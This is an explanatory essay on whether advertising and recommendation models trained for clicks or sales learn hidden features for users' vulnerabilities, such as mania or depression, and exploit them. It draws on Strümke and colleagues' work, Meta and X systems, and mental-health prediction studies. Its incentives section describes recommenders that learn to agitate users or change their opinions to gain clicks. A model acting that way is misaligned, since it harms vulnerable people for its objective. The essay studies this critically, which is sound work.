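# Whether a model not built to detect a vulnerability can learn hidden features for it and exploit them

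## The question and the terms it needs

Advertising and recommendation models are machine-learning systems that choose which advertisement, video, song or post a person sees next. A company trains such a model on records of people's past behaviour to predict or increase a quantity such as clicks, purchases or viewing time, which is called the model's objective. The model isn't built to find vulnerable people, but some of the people in the records are depressed, addicted to gambling, or fourteen years old, and their behaviour presumably differs from other people's in ways that affect what they click and buy. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) asks how anyone can be sure that a model not built to detect a vulnerability "hasn't constructed latent features representing vulnerabilities" and does not exploit them to meet its objective.

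Two of the three researchers, Strümke and Slavkovik, had asked almost the same question a year earlier. In *Explainability for Identification of Vulnerable Groups in Machine Learning Models* (2022), they concluded that neither the usual fairness measures nor the usual methods of explaining a model's outputs could answer it.

In the TED talk *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, Tufekci (2017) gave a thought experiment about selling plane tickets to Las Vegas. She said marketers used to guess who might buy, such as men between 25 and 35, people with a high credit limit, or retired couples. A learning system uses the records of earlier buyers to work out who is likely to buy next. Tufekci raised the possibility that such a system might sell most easily to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase, when many overspend and gamble.

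This example replaces the plane ticket with a casino advertisement. A woman with bipolar disorder is sleeping three hours a night, posting at 4 a.m. and spending freely. The ad system has no record of a diagnosis and contains no psychiatric concepts. But its long record of past users shows that people whose activity looked like hers went on to book casino weekends unusually often. So it shows her the advertisement this week, when she is least able to weigh the offer.

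### How the advertisement reaches her

A recommender starts with a log of each user's behaviour, including pages opened, videos watched to the end, purchases, and the hour of each. The model turns this history into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user, and represents each advertisement or film by a similar list. The simplest recommenders predict a user's interest in an item by taking the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. With two-number lists, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.0) score 0.72, while the same user and a film at (0.1, 0.9) score 0.18. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them, example by example, to better predict what people did. Larger systems replace the inner product with a neural network, but training still sets the numbers in an embedding to whatever values help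 the prediction.

Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how this works for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. A large "user model" reads histories thousands of events long and computes an embedding for each user ahead of time, without information about any particular advertisement. When a user opens the app, a smaller, faster model combines the stored embedding with their latest actions and the candidate advertisements, and ranks the advertisements. *LLaTTE* (2026), the technical paper behind that account, credits this arrangement with a 4.3% rise in conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wanted the person to do, such as booking a room. The platform usually cannot see the booking, so the advertiser reports it in a conversion signal, and those reports become examples for further training.

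An auction then decides whose advertisement appears. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, the advertiser names an optimisation goal and a bid, and the system combines the bid with the probability that the user will produce that result. The goal also determines who receives the advertisement, so an advertiser who asks for app installations reaches people who are more likely to install apps. Suppose, to simplify, that the auction multiplies bid by probability, and that the casino will pay $50 for a booking. If the model predicts that an average user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of booking, one showing to that user is worth half a cent. If it predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance for the woman, a showing to her is worth five cents, and the casino outbids advertisers who would have beaten it for the average user.

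A feed of posts needs no advertiser to work in much the same way. In the code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed, a model reads what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts the probability of fifteen actions for each candidate post. The system then ranks posts by a weighted sum:

Score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. All fifteen are actions a person takes in the app, and none measures the person's well-being. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) pointed out that X's January release left out the actual weights, which determine how much each action counts.

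### Latent features

An input column is a quantity that somebody chose to record and name, such as age, country or date of last purchase. An auditor can read the list of columns and demand that the company remove one. A latent feature is a quantity that the model computes internally from its inputs and that nobody named. Engineers used to design many intermediate quantities by hand, so an auditor could read a list of those too. Meta's model now learns such quantities directly from data, and X claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its ranking.

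A film recommender gives a harmless example. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) trained a simple recommender only on which users had rated which films. It represented each user and each film with an embedding of twenty numbers. They then trained a second network to re-express those embeddings through a small set of units, and looked up which films activated each unit most. For one unit, the top fifty were all horror films. Others responded to science fiction, comedies, action films of the 1990s, and, in one case, popular titles. The recommender had never received a genre label. A language model named the units afterwards, based on the lists of films.

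Such features are hard to see in the raw numbers. Researchers at Amazon, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, describe a user's embedding **u** as approximately a weighted sum:

**u** ≈ Σ wₖ **d**ₖ

Each **d**ₖ is a direction that represents one pattern of behaviour, which Kozaczuk and colleagues call a behavioural mode, and wₖ is that pattern's share of this user's activity. One of their invented shoppers is 0.7 "dog lover" and 0.3 "new parent". The directions overlap because similar patterns produce similar numbers and because there may be more patterns than entries in the list, so no single entry represents "dog lover". As they remark, it is not straightforward to audit what information an embedding contains about a user.

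A latent feature for mania would presumably be a direction along which people score high if they are awake at 4 a.m., post quickly and spend more than they used to. Each of these behaviours is a proxy, something observable that correlates with the condition. Proxies usually occur in people without the condition too. Night-shift workers and parents of newborns are also awake at 4 a.m., and a feature that rises for all of them may be better described as a feature for sleeplessness. Removing a diagnosis column can't prevent a model from learning such a feature if the model never had that column.

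### Vulnerability depends on the context

Strümke and colleagues call a person vulnerable if lasting or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly difficult for that person to choose autonomously and act with full awareness of the consequences. The lasting characteristics are traits, such as an anxiety disorder, and the momentary ones are states, such as an hour of anxiety. The woman in the casino case has both a lasting condition, bipolar disorder, and an acute one, this week's manic episode. The difference matters because a model that updates its profile of a user with every click could respond to the episode as well as to the lasting condition.

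The paper pairs conditions with the settings in which they leave a person exposed. Three of the eight pairs:

| State | Context |
|---|---|
| Increased risk-taking, for example in bipolar disorder | Online gambling |
| Low impulse control, for example in schizophrenia | In-game purchases |
| Feeling sad or down | Shopping as compensation |

The right-hand column matters as much as the left. A readiness to take risks is dangerous when someone is using a betting site but doesn't matter when they are reading a weather forecast. This dependence on context distinguishes vulnerability from a legally protected characteristic such as race, which the law names in advance and protects whatever the person is doing. Strümke and Slavkovik describe protected groups as always vulnerable, whereas other people may be vulnerable only in some contexts or for some periods. They conclude that the number of vulnerable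 groups, and of ways to exploit them, is practically infinite.

This makes a vulnerability much harder to check for. A fairness audit compares how a model treats groups that the law has already defined, and the data often has a column that marks them. No column marks low impulse control, and no single behaviour is unique to it. (Youth is the exception, since the data often includes age.) An auditor therefore has to choose a condition and a context before starting, and a pass applies only to that pair. Strümke and colleagues would have legislators define the full list of pairs and national agencies keep it current. They propose four tests, which cover the training data, the treatment of vulnerable groups, the model's internal state and the features that weigh most in its predictions.

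### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The same paper asks whether models developed for other purposes are "modelling and thus exploiting" information about vulnerability. The word "thus" combines several claims that need to be separated. Five claims are involved in going from a log that contains some 4 a.m. activity to a casino that knowingly profits from mania: presence, encoding, use, exploitation and deliberateness.

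Presence means that the data contain information about the vulnerability. In the casino case, the information is present if the logs of people entering a manic episode differ, on average, from everyone else's. A model may still lose that information if, for example, it compresses each user's history into twenty numbers that keep her taste in hotels but drop the hour at which she searched for them. A model cannot recover a condition that leaves no trace in its inputs.

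Encoding means that the vulnerability can be read from the model's internal state. An investigator would typically look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the embedding alone whether a user is entering a manic episode. Even if the probe succeeds, the choice to show a casino advertisement may not depend on that information. Meta's user model computes its embeddings without reference to any advertisement, and the same embedding is used to rank a great many of them. The embedding might separate manic users from others because that helps to predict late-night food orders, while the predicted chance of a casino booking would be the same without that information.

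If the prediction would change, the model uses what it encodes. This use can be harmless or even protective. For example, if people cancel many of the bookings they make during an episode, and the casino reports only completed stays as conversions, the model would learn to show the woman fewer casino advertisements. A music service might also recommend quiet playlists to people who are up at 4 a.m., and she might enjoy them without coming to any harm.

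Use counts as exploitation only if it serves the objective, does so through the vulnerability, and harms the vulnerable person. The casino case qualifies if the booking becomes more likely because mania has weakened her judgement and she loses money that she would otherwise have kept. Strümke and colleagues write of a condition becoming "entangled with the optimisation criteria", and their example is a social media feed. The same procedure that harmlessly serves a keen cook ever more specific taco recipes may serve ever more hopeless posts to a depressed user, whose engagement rises as the depression deepens. Because the procedure doesn't distinguish between the two users, it is hard to tell when use becomes exploitation by looking at the model alone, without also finding out what happened to the person.

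All of this can happen without anyone intending it. In Tufekci's version, nobody knows what the system has picked up on. Exploitation is incidental when it is a by-product of optimisation, and deliberate when someone or something aims at it or knowingly lets it continue.

When somebody designs a classifier to pick out people with a given condition, the purpose is the designer's. This is the deliberate case in Strümke and Slavkovik's paper, although their statement that a model can identify vulnerable people "accidentally, or deliberately" seems to attribute the intent to the model. Whether a system that outputs probabilities can have aims depends on the definition of intent. The intent of the people around it is easier to judge. A platform's engineers might see that bookings cluster in what look like manic episodes and leave the system running. An analyst at the casino might notice that the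 most profitable guests book before dawn, suspect why, and ask the platform for more customers like them, while the platform receives only conversion signals and a bid.

Tufekci thought that intentions matter less than the structures and business models that technology companies build. That seems right about the harm, since the woman loses the same money whether or not anyone meant to exploit her. It is less convincing about responsibility, because in the analyst's case the casino exploits her deliberately and the platform does so incidentally, although both act through the same model and advertisement.

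## Why training for clicks or sales can produce a hidden feature for a vulnerability

### What the data allow

A model that never sees a diagnosis can learn about a user's condition only from the traces it leaves in her behaviour. Let V stand for the vulnerability (1 if the user is in a manic episode, 0 if she isn't), X for the record of her behaviour, and Z for whatever the model computes from that record, such as her embedding. V can affect Z only by way of X. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then gives

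I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the record can't make the embedding more informative about her episode than the record was. Training on other users' records doesn't remove this limit. The model can learn from them that people who are awake at 4 a.m. book more casino weekends, but it can learn that this woman was awake at 4 a.m. only from her own record.

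Strümke and colleagues use the theorem to justify the first of their four tests, which is whether the data contain enough information about the vulnerability. This information can be indirect. For depression, they mention irregular sleep and reduced physical activity, both of which show up in digital records.

Information must therefore be present in X for Z to encode it, but that isn't sufficient, since Z may drop it. A model can also keep all the information without organizing it usefully. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that if the language model BERT gives every sentence a different representation, that representation contains exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. By the same argument, a recommender that stored each user's log in scrambled form would contain as much information about mania as the log did.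 Exploitation depends on whether training combines the scattered traces into a quantity that changes which advertisement wins.

### How a sales score can become a detector

Suppose the model predicts Y, which is 1 if the user books a casino weekend after seeing the advertisement. A well-trained model's score approximates the probability of a booking given the record, and that probability splits according to whether the user is manic:

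p(Y=1 | X) = Σᵥ p(Y=1 | X, v) · p(v | X)

Now assume that bookings depend on the record only through the episode. Manic users book with probability a, whatever else their record contains, and other users book with probability b. Then

p(Y=1 | X) = b + (a − b) · p(V=1 | X)

The score is a linear function of the probability that the user is manic. If a is larger than b, sorting users by predicted bookings also sorts them by the probability of mania, even though the training data contain no diagnoses. Someone who knew a and b could convert each score into a probability of mania by subtracting b and dividing by a − b.

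The same formula appears in research on noisy labels. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) consider a learner that predicts true labels from examples in which a random process has flipped some of the labels. In the casino case, a booking is a noisy label for mania, and it is wrong when a manic user doesn't book or a non-manic user does. Menon and colleagues assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which here means that manic users book more often than others. If only manic users booked, b would be zero and the score would be proportional to the probability of mania. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) credits Elkan and Noto with formalising the assumptions for that special case in 2008.

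An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 users are manic. Of the users who see the casino advertisement, 10% of manic users and 1% of others book. In the small hours, 60% of manic users are active, compared with 5% of others.

| | Manic | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Active at night | 1,200 | 4,900 | 6,100 |
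| Bookings if the night-active see the advertisement | 120 | 49 | 169 |
| Bookings if the remaining users see it | 80 | 931 | 1,011 |

About 20% of the night-active users are manic, ten times the share in the whole population. About 2.8% of all night-active users book, compared with 1.1% of other users, so a model trained to predict bookings will rank the night-active users first. If the casino shows the advertisement only to them, it will reach 60% of all manic users.

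If the casino instead picked 6,100 users at random, it would get about 72 bookings, 12 from manic users and 60 from others. Targeting users who are active at night raises the total to 169, with 120 from manic users and 49 from others. So the entire gain comes from people in a manic episode. But four in five of the people who see the ad aren't manic, and an analyst who looked through the audience would mostly find night-shift workers and new parents.

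If night activity is the only signal, the model needs no other feature, but this changes when there are several signals. Suppose 60% of manic users and 5% of others also show a sudden rise in spending, and that within each group this rise is unrelated to night activity. Users with neither signal then book at 1.0%, users with one at 1.8%, and users with both at 7.7%, because three-quarters of those with both are manic. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each signal can't reproduce these rates, but a network with room for an intermediate step can. It could first add up the evidence that the signals give about the episode and then compute the booking rate from the total. That total would be a latent feature for mania, since it rises with the probability of an episode and nobody named it. Training won't necessarily arrive at this solution, but it is compact because a single number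 combines the evidence from all the signals.

The assumption behind the linear formula is too strong for real purchases. People who have searched for hotels in Las Vegas presumably book more often whether or not they are manic. Then a and b depend on the record too:

p(Y=1 | X) = b(X) + [a(X) − b(X)] · p(V=1 | X)

A healthy gambler who visits every spring may now score higher than the woman in the casino case, so ranking users by predicted sales no longer ranks them by how likely they are to be manic. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking is preserved for some kinds of error whose rate varies from case to case, roughly those where mistakes are most common when the true label is hardest to guess. I see no reason why purchases should follow that pattern. The formula still shows that an estimate of p(V=1 | X) is most valuable for sales when a user's chance of booking differs a lot between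 an episode and an ordinary week.

### Two routes from the objective to the vulnerability

Bookings are a poor label for mania in the invented example. If all 100,000 users saw the advertisement, manic users would make 200 of the 1,180 bookings, or 17%, but information about mania would still help to predict bookings.

Suppose a betting site asks the platform for people likely to lose more than $5,000 in a month, and 80% of the people who lose that much are addicted to gambling. Four in five conversion signals then come from someone with an addiction, so a model that predicts these conversions well will also predict addiction well. An advertiser can also set up such a label for a benign purpose, as an experiment with cancer-screening advertisements did on live ad systems.

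The two routes need different remedies. Removing information about addiction from the betting site's model would destroy most of its ability to predict heavy losses, so the training objective has to change. When information about a vulnerability is merely helpful for predicting sales, a company might be able to remove it and lose few sales.

In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) tried to remove information about users' gender from a recommender. They first trained a recommender only on which films or songs each user had chosen. A second network could predict users' gender from the recommender's internal state, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) of 0.71 for films and 0.72 for music, where guessing gives 0.5. They then trained a recommender against a network that predicted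 gender, adjusting the recommender to make gender harder to predict. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.57 for films and 0.61 for music. The recommendations were about as good as those of an ordinary recommender trained for the full number of rounds.

So the recommender seems to have needed little of the gender information it had encoded. But the removal was incomplete, since networks trained afterwards could still detect traces that the opposing network had not detected. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends the method to gender and age together.

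A manic episode is rare and temporary, so life events are a closer comparison than gender, which is common and stable. Kozaczuk and colleagues compressed six-month windows of purchases by 5,027 American consumers into embeddings of 128 numbers. They then used the embeddings to search for people who had reported in a survey that they had become parents or moved home. Averaged over the two events, the top of the search ranking contained 5.3 times as many of these people as expected by chance. The embeddings weren't trained for sales, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained for sales would act on such events. But it suggests that an embedding of purchases can capture a temporary state without anyone labelling it.

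A model can even encode information that barely helps with its objective. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of faces. A second network could identify the person's race from the first network's last layer with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Race and gender were nearly unrelated in these photographs, with a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was still about 61% when the first network had been trained on faces of only one race.

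The last layer of the gender classifier represented race, which was almost useless for its task. Song and Shmatikov suggest that some tasks require general features that also happen to serve other tasks. This counts against Strümke and colleagues' inference that if a late layer represents a vulnerability, we can assume that the information was useful to the model and that the model relies on it.

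### When no such feature forms

A weak trace of a vulnerability provides little signal for training. If 6% of manic users and 5% of other users were active at night, 1.22% of night-active users would book, compared with 1.18% of the rest.

Rarity has a similar effect. If only one user in 5,000 is manic and the original 60% and 5% stay the same, the night-active book at 1.02% and everyone else at 1.00%. A model then needs records of about a million night-active users before the gap between the two booking rates is twice its standard error, compared with about 400 under the original numbers. A small hotel chain will never have that many, but a platform the size of Facebook could, so rarity protects people least on the largest systems.

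The size of the embedding also matters, because a short one tends to hold patterns that predict a lot of behaviour across many users, which may leave no room for a feature for a rare state.

Inferring the vulnerability also doesn't improve predictions if other inputs already explain the purchase. Suppose that mania leads people to search for casino hotels, and that manic and non-manic people who search make bookings at the same rate. Then a(X) equals b(X), the probability of mania drops out of the formula, and a model with the searches as input can't predict bookings better by inferring who is manic.

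A network may represent a useful signal only weakly when an easier one is available. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, predicted the correct label equally well. After training, a simple classifier could decode the colour almost perfectly from the network's internal state, but the shape much less well, and from some layers less well than before training. In experiments on strings of ones and zeros, a simple pattern that predicted the label only weakly could suppress a more reliable one that the network had to compute by combining inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that adding more simple features to a dataset tends to suppress the complex ones.

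A manic episode is presumably a complex feature in this sense, since it involves several behaviours that change relative to the person's own past. Whether the person opened the casino's last email is a simple feature. A model might therefore rely on the email and never learn a feature for the episode. But these experiments used small artificial datasets, with 256 training examples in the case of the strings, and the suppression was often only partial. Recommenders train on far more data, and I don't think we can assume the same suppression would happen in them.

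### Unequal treatment without a single feature

A model can treat manic people differently even if it has no feature for mania. For example, a model might predict bookings from forty ordinary habits, such as late food orders, short sessions and hotel searches. Each habit occurs in 30% of manic users and 20% of others. The model starts from a 0.2% chance of a booking and adds 0.1 percentage points for each habit. Manic users have twelve habits on average and others have eight, so their average predicted chances of booking are 1.4% and 1.0%.

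Deleting any one habit narrows that gap by only 0.01 percentage points. No intermediate quantity in the model represents mania. The final score separates the two groups slightly, but it mixes mania with everything else that leads people to book.

Strümke and colleagues propose comparing how a model scores vulnerable people and a control group. If it classifies significantly more of the vulnerable people as potential buyers, they consider it likely that the model exploits information about the vulnerability. However, the forty habits could produce the same result without a feature for the condition. The woman would see the advertisement either way, but with no feature to remove, the model is harder to repair, because deleting one proxy hardly helps.

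### Responding to a state and having a reason to change it

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for working out what an objective encourages a system to do. The method starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision, such as which advertisement to show, and another is its utility, the quantity that the objective rewards. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe. The next step is to consider what the system would do under an optimal policy, a rule for making decisions that achieves the highest expected utility.

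A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. The predictor never sees race, but race still has a response incentive, because changing it could change the school and therefore the predicted grade. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions, because race provides no information about the grade beyond what the school already provides.

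Mania has the same position in the hotel-search example. The objective rewards the ad system for responding to searches, and through them to mania, although a separate feature for mania would add nothing. In the university example, Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by taking away the predictor's access to the high school. Doing the same for an ad system would mean taking away its access to searches, which are among its most valuable inputs.

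An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence a variable as a means to higher utility. It requires a path of this form:

decision → variable → utility

Everitt and colleagues' formal test for an incentive to influence a variable is whether a decision could change expected utility through that variable alone, with the decision's other effects held fixed. Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. If emotional users click more predictably, the recommender may get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

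In the casino case, a response incentive requires only that the episode affect the woman's activity in a way that is useful for choosing the advertisement. A control incentive would also require the advertisement to affect the episode, perhaps by keeping her awake, and the episode to affect bookings that count towards the objective.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change a user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts she would have made with her original opinions. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing her opinions, but it would still choose posts to suit them. A casino ad system redesigned this way would gain nothing by prolonging a manic episode but would still gain by advertising during one, so a system can exploit a vulnerability without a control incentive.

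The training method determines which later effects of a post influence what the system learns. A next-click predictor learns to estimate the chance that a user will click on the post in front of her, and its training error depends only on that click. If the post makes her lose an hour of sleep and click more the next day, the extra clicks don't lower that error. A system trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon instead learns a policy that maximises the total reward over many steps, such as a month of clicks.

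In another invented example, a calm post has a 10% chance of a click and doesn't change the user. An agitating post has only an 8% chance, but it makes her restless, which gives her a 12% chance of clicking on each later post. A system that ranks posts by the chance of the next click chooses the calm one. Over ten posts, though, calm posts alone bring an average of 1.0 clicks, while starting with the agitating post brings 0.08 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.16. The best policy over the long run therefore makes the user restless. Researchers have used simulated users to test whether trained systems learn such policies.

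The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and whoever draws them must already know the causal relationships. The definition of a control incentive also leaves out side effects. A next-click predictor that keeps offering a sleepless user whatever she clicks on at 4 a.m. may keep her awake longer, although it has no incentive to do so. Her extra activity then becomes training data for the next version of the model. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time, which makes this kind of feedback hard to represent.

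It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which kind of system a company is running. The model in X's published code looks like a next-action predictor. But if X's engineers set the unpublished weights to the values that kept users coming back for months, the feed as a whole would be optimised over a long horizon, even though the model learned only to predict the next action.

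## Studies of what behavioural data and user embeddings reveal about mental health

The casino example assumed that 60% of manic users are active in the small hours, compared with 5% of everyone else. In real records the differences are much smaller. Researchers have measured them mostly for depression, usually by collecting the posts or phone logs of people with a diagnosis and training a model to identify them. Success shows that the posts or logs contain information about the diagnosis, but not that a model trained on clicks would extract it.

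Most of these studies report an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In the casino example, night activity alone would have an AUC of 0.78.

### Traces in posts, clicks and phone use

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied patients at a large urban emergency department who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. It compared 114 patients who had a recorded diagnosis of depression with 569 who didn't, using only what each depressed patient had written before the first recorded diagnosis. A model based on words, phrases and topics reached an AUC of 0.69, which is about as accurate as screening questionnaires are when researchers check them against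 medical records.

The signal grew stronger as the diagnosis approached. Among the 307 people who had posted enough text, the AUC was 0.72 for the last six months before diagnosis and 0.62 for a six-month period that ended three months before it. The time of day people posted had almost no predictive value, with an AUC of 0.54. If night activity were a yes-or-no signal, that figure would fit a population in which 13% of depressed people and 5% of others are active at night. These results concern depression rather than mania, and posting times miss people who scroll at 4 a.m. without posting, but the casino example probably made the model's task too easy.

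Social media posts can also help predict other conditions. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019) covered 999 patients and 21 categories of disease. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographics for 18 of the categories, and it did particularly well for diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. But the improvement can be small. In *Head versus heart* (2022), predictions of depression scores from Facebook language correlated at 0.31 with the true scores, compared with 0.25 for predictions from age and gender alone.

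People with depression often write about it, and a model that detected depression only from those posts would reveal little that they hadn't already disclosed. In *Because... I was told... so much*, Weerasinghe, Morales and Greenstadt (2019) tested whether models depend on such posts. They studied 573 Twitter users who had publicly reported a diagnosis, 327 of depression and 246 of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and matched each with a user of similar age and gender. When they used a classifier to find and delete tweets about mental illness, the AUC of their best depression model fell only from 0.864 to 0.851, and that of their best PTSD model from 0.868 to 0.859.

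Much of what remained was style. Depressed users wrote "I" and "myself" more often, swore more, and used "lol" less. But the deletion wasn't complete, since "meds" was still among the most informative words for depression, and "therapist" and "trauma" were among those for PTSD. The models had also learned some patterns that have little to do with illness, such as flagging people who tweeted about the military or about bands popular with the depressed users in the sample.

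Advertising systems depend more on visits, clicks and purchases than on text. Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) studied data closer to this in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*. They logged the websites and apps that 1,146 German adults used on phones, computers or both over six months, and gave them a standard depression questionnaire every month. On phones, people with persistent moderate to severe symptoms did 15% of their browsing and app use between midnight and 6 a.m. and spent 22 minutes a day on entertainment, compared with 11% and 13 minutes for people with minimal symptoms. If the share of night use follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a model using only that share to tell them apart would have an AUC of about 0.59.

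Together, the behaviours that Wang and colleagues measured explained between 3% and 10% of the variation in symptoms. They measured associations, and didn't test whether a model could identify depressed people it had not seen before. People with worse physical symptoms of depression, such as fatigue and poor sleep, spent less time visiting shopping sites on computers. This runs against the link that Strümke and colleagues list between feeling sad or down and shopping as compensation. Time on a site doesn't measure spending, and a tired person might buy more in fewer minutes, but an advertiser couldn't simply assume that depressed users are better customers.

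Some studies of phone data report much better results. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (2025), a systematic review, describes a model that identified people with clinically significant symptoms with an accuracy of 0.91. The model used call logs, text-message data and location, not all of which are available to an ordinary advertising system.

Strümke and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had found passing states harder to recognise than lasting conditions. There has been some progress since. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people reported worse symptoms in months when the share of their phone use that fell at night was unusually high for them. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) used phones and smartwatches to predict how 245 people with depression would answer questions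 about their mood, interest and pleasure at a given moment. In a test on 50 people whose data was not used in training, the models did better than chance, a weak standard, on 12 of 15 questions. They generally needed at least two hours of data. A feed or an ad auction can collect two hours of behaviour from a heavy user in a single evening.

### What happens when the diagnosis is only a stand-in

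Weerasinghe and colleagues studied Twitter users who had announced their own diagnoses. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on such substitutes for clinical diagnoses could identify real patients with schizophrenia. They trained one model on Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, a second on users who had reported a diagnosis, and a third on users whose reports psychiatrists had judged to be genuine. They trained a fourth on posts by patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. They then tested all four on distinguishing 20 other patients from 9 healthy people.

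| Who the model learned from | AUC on similar people | AUC on the patient test |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Users who reported a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Users whose reports psychiatrists accepted | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinically diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

An AUC of 0.20 means the model usually ranked healthy people as more likely than patients to have schizophrenia. The followers of a support organisation probably include carers, clinicians and campaigners, and the model learned to treat words such as "stigma" and "mental health" as signs of schizophrenia. It also treated swearing as a sign of health, so it missed a patient who swore a lot.

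The test included only 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers. With so few people, the AUC of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 0.12, so neither 0.38 nor 0.51 is distinguishable from guessing. The three models were also trained on Twitter data, whereas 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found the language of the two sources similar, but the change of platform may still explain part of the drop.

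Strümke and colleagues cite this result as a warning against clinical use, but still conclude that digital traces can be linked to mental health. That seems right, because some of the evidence doesn't rely on stand-ins. Eichstaedt and colleagues used medical records, and the fourth model in the table recognised patients fairly well. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (2020) also used clinically confirmed diagnoses, and its models could identify people with schizophrenia-spectrum and mood disorders from Facebook activity more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. The objection does apply to the highest figures from self-reported diagnoses, including the 0.86 for depression on Twitter, which may partly measure how people who discuss their illness in public differ from everyone else.

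The Twitter models' failure is weaker evidence against the claim that an advertising model could exploit a vulnerability. They failed because they learned to predict one thing, such as who follows a support organisation, and then had to predict another. An advertising model learns from purchases and has to predict purchases, often by the same people on the same platform, so its predictions don't need to match a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

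A model that is poor at diagnosis can still be good enough to raise sales. Weerasinghe and colleagues considered a depression model that flagged 78% of depressed users and 29% of the others. They calculated that if it were applied to American adults, 6.7% of whom had reported a major depressive episode in 2016, only 16% of the people it flagged would be depressed. They concluded that nobody should use such a model alone to diagnose people.

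Suppose, using invented rates, that 2% of depressed people and 1% of others buy a product after seeing an advertisement. If the seller shows it to everyone, 1.07% buy. If the seller shows it only to the people flagged, 1.16% buy, which is 9% more sales per advertisement. With the booking rates from the casino example, 10% and 1%, the gain is 54%. Meta's engineers thought a 4.3% rise in conversions worth reporting, but they were improving a system that already worked well, whereas the 9% is a gain over choosing people at random.

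Five in six of the people flagged aren't depressed, but showing them an advertisement costs the seller very little, whereas a wrong diagnosis can seriously harm a patient. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that many of the people their models wrongly flagged expressed anger or low mood, and suggested that unethical advertisers might still be interested in them.

The objection is a bigger problem for anyone auditing an advertising model. A probe trained on users with self-reported diagnoses might detect talk about illness and miss most patients. The auditor could then conclude that a model doesn't encode the condition when it does, or that it does when it encodes only an interest in mental health campaigns. A reliable audit would need clinical diagnoses for people whose embeddings the auditor can also see, and few organisations have both.

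### Embeddings that nobody trained to find illness

The models described so far learned from labels that marked who was ill. An early test without such labels comes from Amir, Coppersmith and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Mental Health from Social Media with Neural User Embeddings*. They used the same collection of Twitter users that Weerasinghe and colleagues later studied, and gave each user an embedding of 400 numbers. One of their training methods took a word that the user had written in a tweet and a word that did not occur in it. It then adjusted the user's embedding to reduce this quantity:

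loss = max(0, 1 − **w** · **u** + **w̃** · **u**)

Here **u** is the user's embedding, **w** represents the word that occurred, and **w̃** represents the word that didn't. The loss is zero when the inner product of **u** and **w** exceeds that of **u** and **w̃** by at least 1. Training therefore optimises the embedding only to predict what the user writes.

For each user, Amir and colleagues then ranked all the others by how similar their embeddings were. People with the same condition as that user ranked slightly higher than the rest, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.59 for the three training methods tried. This was significantly better than the 0.5 expected if the embeddings captured nothing about mental health, but the groups overlapped heavily.

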